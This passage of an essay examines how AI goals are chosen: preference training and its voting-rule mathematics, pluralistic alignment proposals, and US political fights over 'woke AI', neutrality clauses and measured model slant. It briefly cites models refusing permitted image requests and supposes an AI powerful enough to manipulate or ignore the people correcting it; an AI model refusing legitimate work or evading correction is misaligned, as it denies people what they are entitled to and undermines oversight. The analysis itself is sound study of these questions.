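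The essay argues for this separation to get more people to work on goals. It attributes the neglect of goals to Yudkowsky, who discouraged members of an early mailing list from debating what the world should be like after superintelligence because he expected them to waste time on politics. The essay says this was probably right then, but that less scrupulous people may choose the goals if researchers keep avoiding the subject. So the separation can support either postponing the choice of goals or starting on it immediately.

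The same engine can power a trip to any destination only because every destination is on a road. Improving the engine won't get the car to an island. The comparison therefore assumes that one kind of vehicle can reach every goal we might want to give an AI.

### Goals that suit one method and not another

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the technical and moral parts of alignment are "not orthogonal", meaning that the choice of method affects which values an AI can have. He doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that people can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards.

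Gabriel's main example is reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness overall. Rights are harder to express as rewards. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 50 for pushing a patient aside. If one push lets it make six extra deliveries, it gains 10 points overall. A bigger penalty would make pushing worthwhile less often, but a right is supposed to rule out the push whatever the gain. Engineers can impose limits separately from the reward, but Gabriel notes that they must then specify every limit in advance, and that the AI tends to respect the limits only approximately.

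Gabriel also thought that theories based on giving reasons, such as Immanuel Kant's, would require abilities that most AI systems of the time lacked. Today's chatbots discuss reasons fluently, and developers can train them on written principles that mention rights. His examples now look dated, but this change supports his general point, because values that could not be expressed with one method became easier to express with another.

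Grietzer calls the assumption that any method will do for any goal "content indifference", and suggests that goals may instead have different "type-signatures". This is a programmer's term for the kinds of input a function takes and the kinds of output it returns. Winning at chess suits training with a reward, because a program can check who won. Tact is hard to put into a formula, but it suits training on people's comparisons, because people can usually say which of two replies is more tactful. Keeping a secret for ten years suits neither method very well, since no single reply shows whether the AI will do it.

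Grietzer concedes that someone might discover a fully general method, perhaps by reading goals from people's brains, but thinks it equally plausible that nobody will. Emergent misalignment gives the criticism some support, because simple retraining doesn't easily produce what the security teacher wanted, an honest AI that writes flawed code.

These arguments are compatible with Arbital's claim that the technical problems overlap. For example, a reliable test for deception would help someone building a utilitarian AI as much as someone building a Kantian one. But the arguments do count against leaving the choice of values until the end, because developers who perfect whatever is easiest to train may find that their methods don't suit the values they eventually choose. Grietzer adds that early AI systems will affect the economy and what people believe, so they may influence which goals people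 choose for later systems.

### Where choices enter preference training

Having an AI learn values from people still requires someone to make choices about values. Gabriel considers several versions of this approach, such as imitating a moral expert or inferring values from records of how large numbers of people behave. In each case, someone has to pick the expert, or decide whether the records should include people who are plainly unethical.

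Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has the same difficulty. Developers choose questions, and a chatbot writes at least two answers to each. Raters then say which answer is better, following guidelines that may or may not explain what "better" means. A second AI, the *reward model*, learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

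By this point, the developers have chosen the questions, the guidelines and the raters. OpenAI acknowledged in its InstructGPT paper that the training aligned the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not with human values in any broader sense. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the passage.

### Sixty raters against forty

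The developers also have to combine judgements that conflict. Suppose a company is training an assistant for college applicants, and 100 raters compare two answers. Answer A describes life on campus, and answer B explains the Pell Grant, which helps American students from poorer families pay for college. Sixty raters prefer A and forty prefer B. (The grant comes from an example by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, though the numbers here are new.)

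Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that a rater prefers A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. For a probability of 0.6, the gap must be ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.405. The reward model learns only this gap from the hundred judgements about A and B.

The reward model would have learned the same number from a hundred people who each slightly preferred A and picked it six times in ten. The number therefore doesn't show whether the public is divided or undecided. It also doesn't show who the forty were, and they might be the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information "hidden context" because it influences the raters but the reward model never receives it.

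The reward model also loses the strength of the preferences. Suppose getting A is worth 1 point more than B to each of the sixty, and getting B is worth 10 points more than A to each of the forty. Giving everyone B would then produce 400 points of benefit, compared with 60 for giving everyone A, but the reward model would still score A higher by 0.405.

The next step can turn a modest majority into unanimity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that if developers train the chatbot only to maximise its score, the best policy is to give answer A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse" and describes the mathematics as almost trivial.

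In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, full training has this effect:

odds of giving A after training = odds before training × 1.5^(1/β)

The 1.5 comes from the raters' split of 60 to 40. The result depends heavily on β and on where the chatbot started:

| Chance of giving A before training | Strength of the penalty (β) | Chance of giving A after training |
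|---|---|---|
| 50% | No penalty | 100% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 10% | 1 | 14% |

In the third row, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split only because it started out giving the two answers equally often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty that would reproduce the split reliably. It recommends this penalty only for questions that depend on opinion, because if 40 percent of raters got a sum wrong, the chatbot would give the wrong answer 40 percent of the time.

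Matching the split doesn't solve the problem for these students. If a chatbot gives answer A to a random 60 percent of users, about 60 percent of the poorer students will get that answer and won't hear about the grant.

### What happens when there is a third answer

With only two answers, the reward model scores the majority's choice higher, but this isn't always true when there are more. Suppose the company adds answer C, a general warning about debt. The sixty rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

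Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (campus life) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (the grant) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (debt warning) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

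Now B wins, although sixty of the hundred raters still like A best and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that preference training may leave majorities dissatisfied in this way and also erase minority views. The learned ranking is B, A, C, which is no rater's own ranking. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes the general point that the most likely reward function is often not the best one for any individual.

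The result also gives raters a reason to lie. If the sixty pretended to prefer the debt warning to the grant, B's average would fall to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50, so A would win again.

Adding answer C determines which answer the students get, so the choice of values continues after the guidelines are finished, even though the engineer who adds the answer probably thinks of it as collecting more data.

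Better methods can keep more of the disagreement. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives a proof that training with a single reward model can't align a chatbot with sufficiently diverse preferences, so some researchers use several models or a richer one. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. In a test on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, this method detected the conflict between the two without labels showing which was which. When they had the model rate answers with widely spread scores more cautiously, it was much less likely to favour answers in which a user had tricked a chatbot into ignoring its safety training.

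But somebody must still decide how to handle a disagreement once it is visible. Caution makes sense when people disagree about instructions for a weapon, but it might also suppress good advice on any divisive subject. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* describes a method for finding outcomes that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the original case, both A and B pass that test, so it can't be used to choose between them.

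### The dispute over "human values"

If preference training learns the choices of particular raters, "teaching an AI human values" is an odd description of it. In the discussion attached to *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, critics of the phrase "human values" want people to state whose preferences they mean, and under what conditions. One suggests wording such as "the preferences you, the reader, would have, after thinking for many hours", and would like any claim that everyone is morally obliged to respect those preferences to be stated separately.

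The post defends the phrase for its vagueness, because a more specific one would invite the arguments about targets that the post is meant to avoid. "Preferences" also has an established mathematical meaning. The post sometimes needs a name for something about people that isn't quite their preferences, goals or morals. Nobody understands this thing well yet, but scientists sometimes name things before they can define them.

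One reply points out that readers won't know the vagueness is deliberate, and suggests "alignment target" or "developer's goal" instead. The post's author largely agrees when the topic is AI, which settles most of the practical dispute. "The developer's goal" makes clear whose goal it is without implying, as "human values" does, that all of humanity was consulted.

Naming the person whose preferences an AI should follow still leaves open whether it should follow that person's immediate or underlying preferences. Another participant observes that someone may want to go to a shop only because she thinks it has the food she wants. If the shop is closed, she no longer wants to go, though her underlying preferences haven't changed.

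Smart and colleagues examined 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. About 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a substitute, and 91 percent didn't specify which group's values an AI should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many raters they used, and the number was usually below 100.

The percentages are approximate. The two people who read each paper agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether it defined values, and 53 percent of the time on whether it described them "thickly", as part of a way of life. Still, reading some papers differently would be very unlikely to bring the 91 percent figure below half.

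Smart and colleagues also argue that preference training commits researchers to a theory borrowed from economics, in which values are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single quantity. This goes too far, because a utility function can represent the preferences of a woman who cares about love, justice and piety for their own sake, provided she can always rank the possible outcomes. Some people would say that they can't always do this, because they can't weigh piety against other things.

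Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fit a utility function better than smaller models' do. Smart and colleagues suggest this is unsurprising, since developers train models with methods based on utility. If they are right, the training method affects a model's preferences whatever values the raters have, which would be further evidence against content indifference. But the training method alone doesn't explain why the fit improves with size.

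### Aligning AI without agreeing on values

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) propose aligning AI with good ways of reasoning, such as recognising the limits of its knowledge and considering several points of view, rather than looking for one set of values. They warn that aligning AI with today's values could freeze those values and hold back moral progress. An AI that reasons well might lean towards doing nothing if an action would be harmful by any of several conflicting norms.

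This seems a useful habit for an AI, but it isn't neutral, because doing nothing suits people who are content with how things are. Several psychological theories of wisdom that Johnson and colleagues summarise also include moral requirements, such as pursuing the common good, so somebody would have to say what the common good is.

*Societal and technological progress* (2025) is more radical. It objects to the idea that moral disagreements are mistakes that enough intelligence would correct, and finds this idea in Yudkowsky's plan to aim AI at what better-informed people would want. It borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the laws, customs and institutions that let them live together. For example, members of opposing parties can pass a budget without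 first agreeing about justice.

On this view, an AI should behave appropriately for its setting. A joke that would be fine from an assistant for comedy writers might be unacceptable from one that handles technical support. The paper recommends four things:

- giving AI systems much more information about where they are and whom they are dealing with;
- letting communities adjust the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society;
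- having systems keep learning from approval and disapproval;
- dividing authority over them among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

This would help with the college assistant. With information that a student came from a poor family, it could explain the grant to her and describe campus life to somebody else, and nobody would have to average the sixty with the forty. The paper also makes a good case that even adopting the goal of preventing human extinction requires arguing about values, because people would still have to decide which sacrifices are acceptable now and who should make them, and some cultures rank sacred values above survival.

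The paper partly acknowledges the proposal's drawbacks. The plan requires a lot of personal data, since an assistant can't adapt to a student's income without knowing it. The paper suggests technical and legal protections, such as processing the data on the user's own device. It also rejects the charge of relativism, arguing that norms may vary but the methods of keeping the peace can be studied rigorously and judged by whether they work. But peace is itself a value, and a community can be peaceful because its weaker members have given up.

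People within a community also disagree. If a town votes 60 to 40 on how its assistant should talk to teenagers about sex, the minority has the same complaint as before, and dividing the town into smaller communities would only make the groups smaller. The plan would also still have common rules, because the company that supplies the underlying model would keep its "fundamental safety guardrails", and somebody has to choose those for everyone.

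The quilt also requires AI systems that can learn and follow almost any community's norms, which is close to the general-purpose aiming that Gabriel and Grietzer doubt is possible. Gabriel thinks openness to many values is a good aim for designers, but that they would have to pursue it deliberately.

The most serious difficulty is an AI powerful enough to manipulate or ignore the people correcting it. The paper proposes that society build decentralised forms of feedback that grow stronger when something tries to manipulate them, but it doesn't explain how. Disapproval influences people largely because they need one another, and a sufficiently powerful AI might not need anyone.

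## Why talk of alignment and values sounds political

How to divide authority over AI systems among users, companies and governments is a political question, and in the United States all three have started fighting over it. Some of the hostility to words like "alignment" and "values" is ordinary partisanship, but some comes from more specific worries. People may suspect that an "aligned" AI has taken somebody's side, that its "values" belong to one party or culture, or that the phrase "human values" hides who chose them. Better wording might relieve one of these worries but not the others.

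### Taking a side

Aligned countries are on the same side, so a person who hears that an AI is aligned may reasonably ask whose side it is on. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense was about this question, although neither side needed the word "aligned" to argue it. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the department promised not to use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained on television that Anthropic wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The department labelled Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

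From Michael's position, an AI that follows its maker's limits is on its maker's side. But if Anthropic had dropped the limits, the AI would have been on the Pentagon's side, and people under surveillance could have made the same complaint.

The government briefly considered settling such disputes by contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted standard terms for AI after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls it. The draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The agency retreated from this in June 2026, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains. Such a licence would have let whoever was in government decide how to use the AI, within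 whatever the law allowed at the time, so it wouldn't have made the AI neutral.

### A party's morals

In American politics, "values" often means the morals of a particular group, as in "family values". In July 2025, President Trump signed an order about the AI that federal agencies buy. At the signing, he objected to the values he thought the models already had, saying that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports.

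Other people object that AI models don't have enough of the right values. Reason, a libertarian magazine, sided with Anthropic over surveillance and concluded that AI models should behave ethically, which it took to mean training them to be more libertarian. A socialist who agreed with Reason about surveillance might still see this as a plan to train AI on a party's political programme.

Republicans and Democrats seem to value different things. *Aligned, but with whom?* (Koenfucius, 2026) cites a Gallup poll about which values the country most needs. Patriotism was chosen by 46 percent of Republicans and 6 percent of Democrats, while equality was chosen by 44 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans. The two values look about equally popular when averaged over all Americans, so a developer who trained an AI on the average would miss the disagreement.

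People were naming what they thought was most needed, so the figures don't show that Republicans dislike equality or that Democrats dislike their country. About a third of Americans named honesty and responsibility. People may agree much more about what is good than about what is in short supply. But an AI that has to choose between two good things needs an order of priority, and the parties differ on that order.

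### Who "human" refers to

The phrase "human values" sounds as if everybody had a say, but in practice a company chose the raters and wrote their guidelines. Koenfucius asks "who is the 'we'" that AI is supposed to be aligned with, and gives the example of a navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street. The drivers get home sooner but the residents get the traffic, so the app can't give both groups of people what they want.

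David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and is a former White House AI chief, thinks AI companies' talk of alignment partly reflects commercial self-interest. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In a post carried by the Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He pointed out that the companies could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that do unauthorised things. The companies could call it alignment if they wanted, he wrote, but it was also "just giving customers what they want". If they refused to slow down without new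 regulation, he would suspect a bid for "regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

Sacks was mainly suspicious of the moral prestige that the word "alignment" carries. If alignment is ordinary product quality, a company deserves no more political influence for working on it than a carmaker does for fitting brakes that work.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took alignment more seriously but defined it in much the same way. In a post quoted in the same report, he called alignment "fundamental" to Meta's plans because people need agents they can trust "to reliably do what they ask". He also thought it could become what limits how fast companies scale up their models. Sacks and Wang might disagree about how hard alignment is, but both avoid the vague term "human values" by naming the customer or user instead.

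That works well when the instructions affect only the person giving them, but less well for the landlord who wanted forged letters, since he was a customer too. Sacks's own argument depends on more than customers' wishes, because the victims of a cyberattack usually haven't bought anything from the AI's maker. They can influence the company's behaviour only if courts or legislatures let them recover damages. Someone therefore has to decide which harms to outsiders a company must pay for, which is a familiar political question.

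### What the July 2025 order requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy a language model only if it follows two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they should be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

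The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user. For example, a student could ask for a socialist's case for rent control, and a company could reveal its model's slant by publishing its system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.

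The order applies only to what the government buys. It allows exceptions for national security systems, and it directs officials to account for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive. But if a vendor broke the rules and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Vendors have to supply at least four things:

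- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the system or the data behind it;
- instructions for users;
- some way for users to complain about biased answers.

Agencies can ask for more information, including the system prompt, the results of bias tests and any changes a company made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office renews it. The guidance repeats the order's principle of neutrality almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI".

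### From intentions to results

Vought left agencies to write the contract terms, and their terms were quite different. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a clause for contracts in which AI plays a major part. The contractor must ensure that its system doesn't "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The contractor must also test for bias, repeat the checks every year and correct serious problems at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't comply, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

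The order prohibits developers from deliberately putting judgements into a model. The department's clause covers unintended slant, so a company acting in good faith could break it by training a model on ordinary internet text that happened to lean one way. The difference resembles the one between intent alignment and outcome alignment.

The clause can also bring truthfulness into conflict with neutrality. Suppose one party's leaders say that crime rose last year, and reliable figures show that it fell. A truthful answer makes those leaders look bad, and if they make more false claims than their rivals, this will happen to them more often. The department could reasonably reply that this isn't what it means by favouring a party. But then someone has to decide which disputes are factual before anyone can test the model for bias.

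The GSA, by contrast, removed the unbiased AI principles from its contract clause. Its June draft required contractors to develop and monitor their models according to those principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to parts of the draft, including the principles. The final clause, issued on 28 September, replaced the principles with a single duty to use reasonable efforts to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026).

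The neutrality rule was only partly removed. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone, but the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend its use at any time. The new terms become mandatory on 19 October 2026. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor's bill for removing the system is capped at 25 percent of the affected order's value.

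### The case for requiring neutrality

Supporters of the order can point to actual failures. The order describes one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third gave the answer that nobody should "misgender" another person, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

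The pictures are the best of these examples because their mistakes don't depend on anybody's politics. We know roughly what the men who signed the American Constitution looked like. A school that asked for a picture of them and got an inaccurate one would have good reason to complain, and would have the same reason if the developers' motives had been conservative.

The government also has good reason to care whether the models it buys are politically slanted. Civil servants work for governments of both parties, so an assistant that helps them draft letters to the public shouldn't promote either one. The order leaves companies free to sell whatever models they like to everyone else. It is also milder than its title suggests, because a company can disclose an ideological judgement instead of removing it.

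Several critics accept part of this. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’* that bias is a significant problem in various models and that she wants the government to test for it.

### Neutral between what?

McSherry objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which she said could mean very different things to different people. She feared that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even the GSA's milder duty to be accurate and objective left officials some room to pressure a vendor, though he considered it a better balance than the earlier drafts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah"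 and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

The order itself gives critics their best evidence, because it names one ideology as a danger to reliable AI and none from the other side. Its description of DEI includes the suppression of facts, which nobody defends, but also the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists disagree about how much these concepts explain. Suppose a civil servant asks a model why black and white Americans differ in average wealth. An answer would be one-sided if it treated systemic racism as the whole explanation or never mentioned it. A rule against incorporating the concept would exclude even an answer that described the disagreement fairly.

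Vought's guidance is easier to defend because it drops the example. But "neutral" still needs a reference point, which could be the midpoint between the two main American parties, the average opinion of the world's population, or the middle of the range of expert positions. These differ widely on subjects such as gun ownership and health insurance. Choosing the first makes American voters the standard, which may be right for an American agency but isn't itself a neutral choice.

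This argument shows that requiring neutrality involves a choice about values. It doesn't show that all answers are equally slanted, though critics sometimes write as if it did. People can disagree about what a map should leave out, but a map that puts Boston in Ohio is wrong. The founders' portraits were factually wrong too. The government could have got much of what it wanted from the neutrality principle by requiring truth-seeking alone, which is roughly the position the GSA eventually took.

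### Perceived slant

Whether researchers find that models lean to one side depends partly on whether they ask people for their impressions or compare the models' answers with a standard. The largest study of impressions is *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The researchers collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and had about 10,000 Americans judge which way the answers leaned, which produced over 180,000 assessments.

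On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant, though Republicans perceived it more strongly. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant in the new answers.

These findings give a company good reason to worry about its reputation, since the people who judged the answers were the sort who use its products. They are weaker evidence that the answers were unfair. An accurate answer may seem left-wing to everyone if the facts on that question favour the left, or right-wing if they favour the right. People also judge an answer against what they think of as the middle. The agreement between the parties makes it less likely that people only imagined the slant, but both groups can share a mistaken idea of where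 the middle is.

### Measured slant

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tried to measure slant with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of work from opposite sides, such as an essay defending the Democratic approach to health care and another defending the Republican one. A language model, rather than the public, judged whether the tested model answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. If the tested model wrote, for example, four careful paragraphs for one side and three grudging sentences for the other, the pair counted against it.

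By this standard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 95 and 94 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent.

Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the judge, so its good scores deserve some caution. But it published the method, and two competitors scored higher. The test also ranked Google above OpenAI, as the Hoover study did, though the two studies used different versions of the models.

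Both studies can still be right if a model looks slanted in one and fair in the other. A model might write equally good essays for each party on request but lean left whenever someone asks a plain question. The essays test how it treats people who have already taken a side, while its answers to plain questions are closer to what most users would notice. The Department of Energy's clause mentions "prompt-pair" tests, which a contractor could pass with a model that most Americans think is biased.

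An even score isn't always desirable either. If one request in a pair asks the model to defend something false, a good model should help less with that request. Whoever writes the pairs has to pick topics where equal treatment is fair, and that choice is again a judgement about values.

### Would other words help?

One proposed remedy is to speak of intent, safety or control instead of values. These narrower words discourage people from imagining that engineers are installing a moral code, but they leave open whose intent AI should follow and who should control it. In the Pentagon dispute, both sides could have said they wanted people to control AI, but they disagreed about which people. Reason quotes Julian Assange's view that privacy activists can't trust a government to do what it says, so "human control" won't reassure someone who thinks the humans in control are the danger.

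"Safety" has also become political. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. The old name could cover a chatbot that insults people as well as one that helps them make a weapon, and ministers wanted to drop the first association. The new name makes the institute's job clearer, but excluding insults from that job was still a decision someone had to make.

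### Following the user

Another option is to let each user decide. The July 2025 order permits a model to take a political position when the user prompts it to, and so does the Department of Energy. A conservative and a socialist could then each get help with a speech, and no company would have to choose between patriotism and equality for the whole country.

Most people don't state their politics when they ask a question, so a model usually has to answer without knowing them. If a student types "Is the minimum wage a good idea?", the model could by default give a view, set out both sides or refuse to discuss the matter, and millions of students would get the same treatment. It could instead guess her politics from earlier conversations and tell her what she probably wants to hear. That might please more users, but it would make the model less useful to someone trying to find out whether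 she was wrong.

Somebody must also decide when the model should refuse. One user might ask for a fiery speech about immigration, and another for a list of his immigrant neighbours' addresses. A rule that treats these requests differently has to give some weight to people who aren't users.

### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offers a test for a model's default answer to a controversial question. The model should aim for "maximum equal approval", which means that people on each side approve of the answer at the same rate and that this rate is as high as possible.

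Suppose a user asks whether gun laws should be stricter, and a company finds out what Democrats and Republicans think of four possible answers:

| Answer | Approval among Democrats | Approval among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for stricter laws | 90% | 10% |
| Declines to discuss the subject | 25% | 25% |
| Gives the best arguments for each side | 70% | 70% |
| Gives the same arguments with more statistics | 85% | 75% |

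Under a strict reading of the rule, the third answer is best, because its approval rates are equal and higher than the refusal's. But more people in both parties like the fourth answer. It would be best under a slightly different rule, which is to maximise approval on whichever side approves less, even though this leaves a gap of ten points. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much equal approval matters when both sides could be happier without it.

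This improves on ordinary preference training. When sixty raters outvoted forty, the reward model learned to favour the majority's answer. Stray's rule would give the two groups equal weight, so the company couldn't raise its score by pleasing only the larger one.

The company would have to define the sides, though. Democrats and Republicans are obvious candidates for an American question about guns, but they leave out independents, and India or Germany would need different ones. If the company recognised every small faction, there might be no answer that all of them approved of at a decent rate, but smaller groups would have no influence if it recognised only the two largest.

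Equal approval also has the same weakness as the Hoover study, because it measures perceived slant. Both sides might approve of an answer that flatters them or politely leaves out an awkward fact. Stray's rule applies to controversial questions, so a company could exempt plain matters of fact, but people often disagree about which questions those are. For example, whether vaccines cause autism is controversial among the public but not among the scientists who study it.

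### Publishing the values

A company can also admit that it is choosing values and make its choices public. Anthropic did this in January 2026 when it published a long document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have and which it uses to train them. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people across the political spectrum would see as fair. Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, much as a professional dealing with the public would.

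Publishing a constitution is the best answer to the worry that the phrase "human values" obscures who chooses those values, because the company's name is on the document. Critics can also quote a passage and argue with it. The July 2025 order lets companies meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by publishing documents of this kind. The Department of Energy's clause is stricter, because its rule on default answers makes an exception only when the user explicitly asks for a perspective. A company that openly published a conservative constitution might therefore comply with the order but violate the clause.

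Publishing Claude's constitution doesn't give the public a vote on it. Anthropic wrote the document and can revise it. The constitution puts supporting human oversight of AI ahead of Claude's broader ethical judgement for now, and where people with authority over Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making has the final say. There are sensible reasons for this, since nobody can yet check whether a model's ethical judgement is reliable. But for a citizen who distrusts the company, the document only confirms that Anthropic is in charge.

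The document also doesn't prove that the models behave as it describes. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was about limits the company had stated openly, so people can know exactly what a company's values are and still object to them.

### Is "orthogonality" more neutral?

Bostrom's term "orthogonality" has one political advantage, which is its neutrality. The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent AI could have patriotic goals, egalitarian goals or the goal of making paperclips. It doesn't recommend any of these, so no party gains much from it.

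Some people think the orthogonality thesis implies moral relativism. If a graph shows a murderous AI and a kind one at the same level of intelligence and labels neither as mistaken, a reader may conclude that its author thinks neither is better. The accusation of relativism has a long history, particularly among religious and conservative people.

Yudkowsky, who did much to spread the thesis, denies that he is a relativist. In a series of 2008 essays, he argued that the word "right" refers to something that stays the same when people's desires change. If a pill made everyone want to kill, killing would still not be right, and people would just have stopped caring about what is right. He also imagined a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of certain sizes and argues fiercely about which heaps are correct. In his view, these creatures, like the paperclip maximizer, aren't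 disagreeing with humans about morality.

A critic could answer that this ties the meaning of "right" to what humans happen to care about, and that a pebble-sorter could say the same of its own word for what it cares about. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a form of relativism, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the answer. Someone who believes that God forbids murder can still accept that a clever machine might murder people, as some clever people do.

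The thesis also bears on the July 2025 order, which treats truth-seeking and neutrality as going together. If the thesis is correct, a model that cared only about the facts would not necessarily be fair to everyone. Two models could know all the same facts about the United States, admit the same uncertainties, and still differ over whether patriotism or equality should come first.
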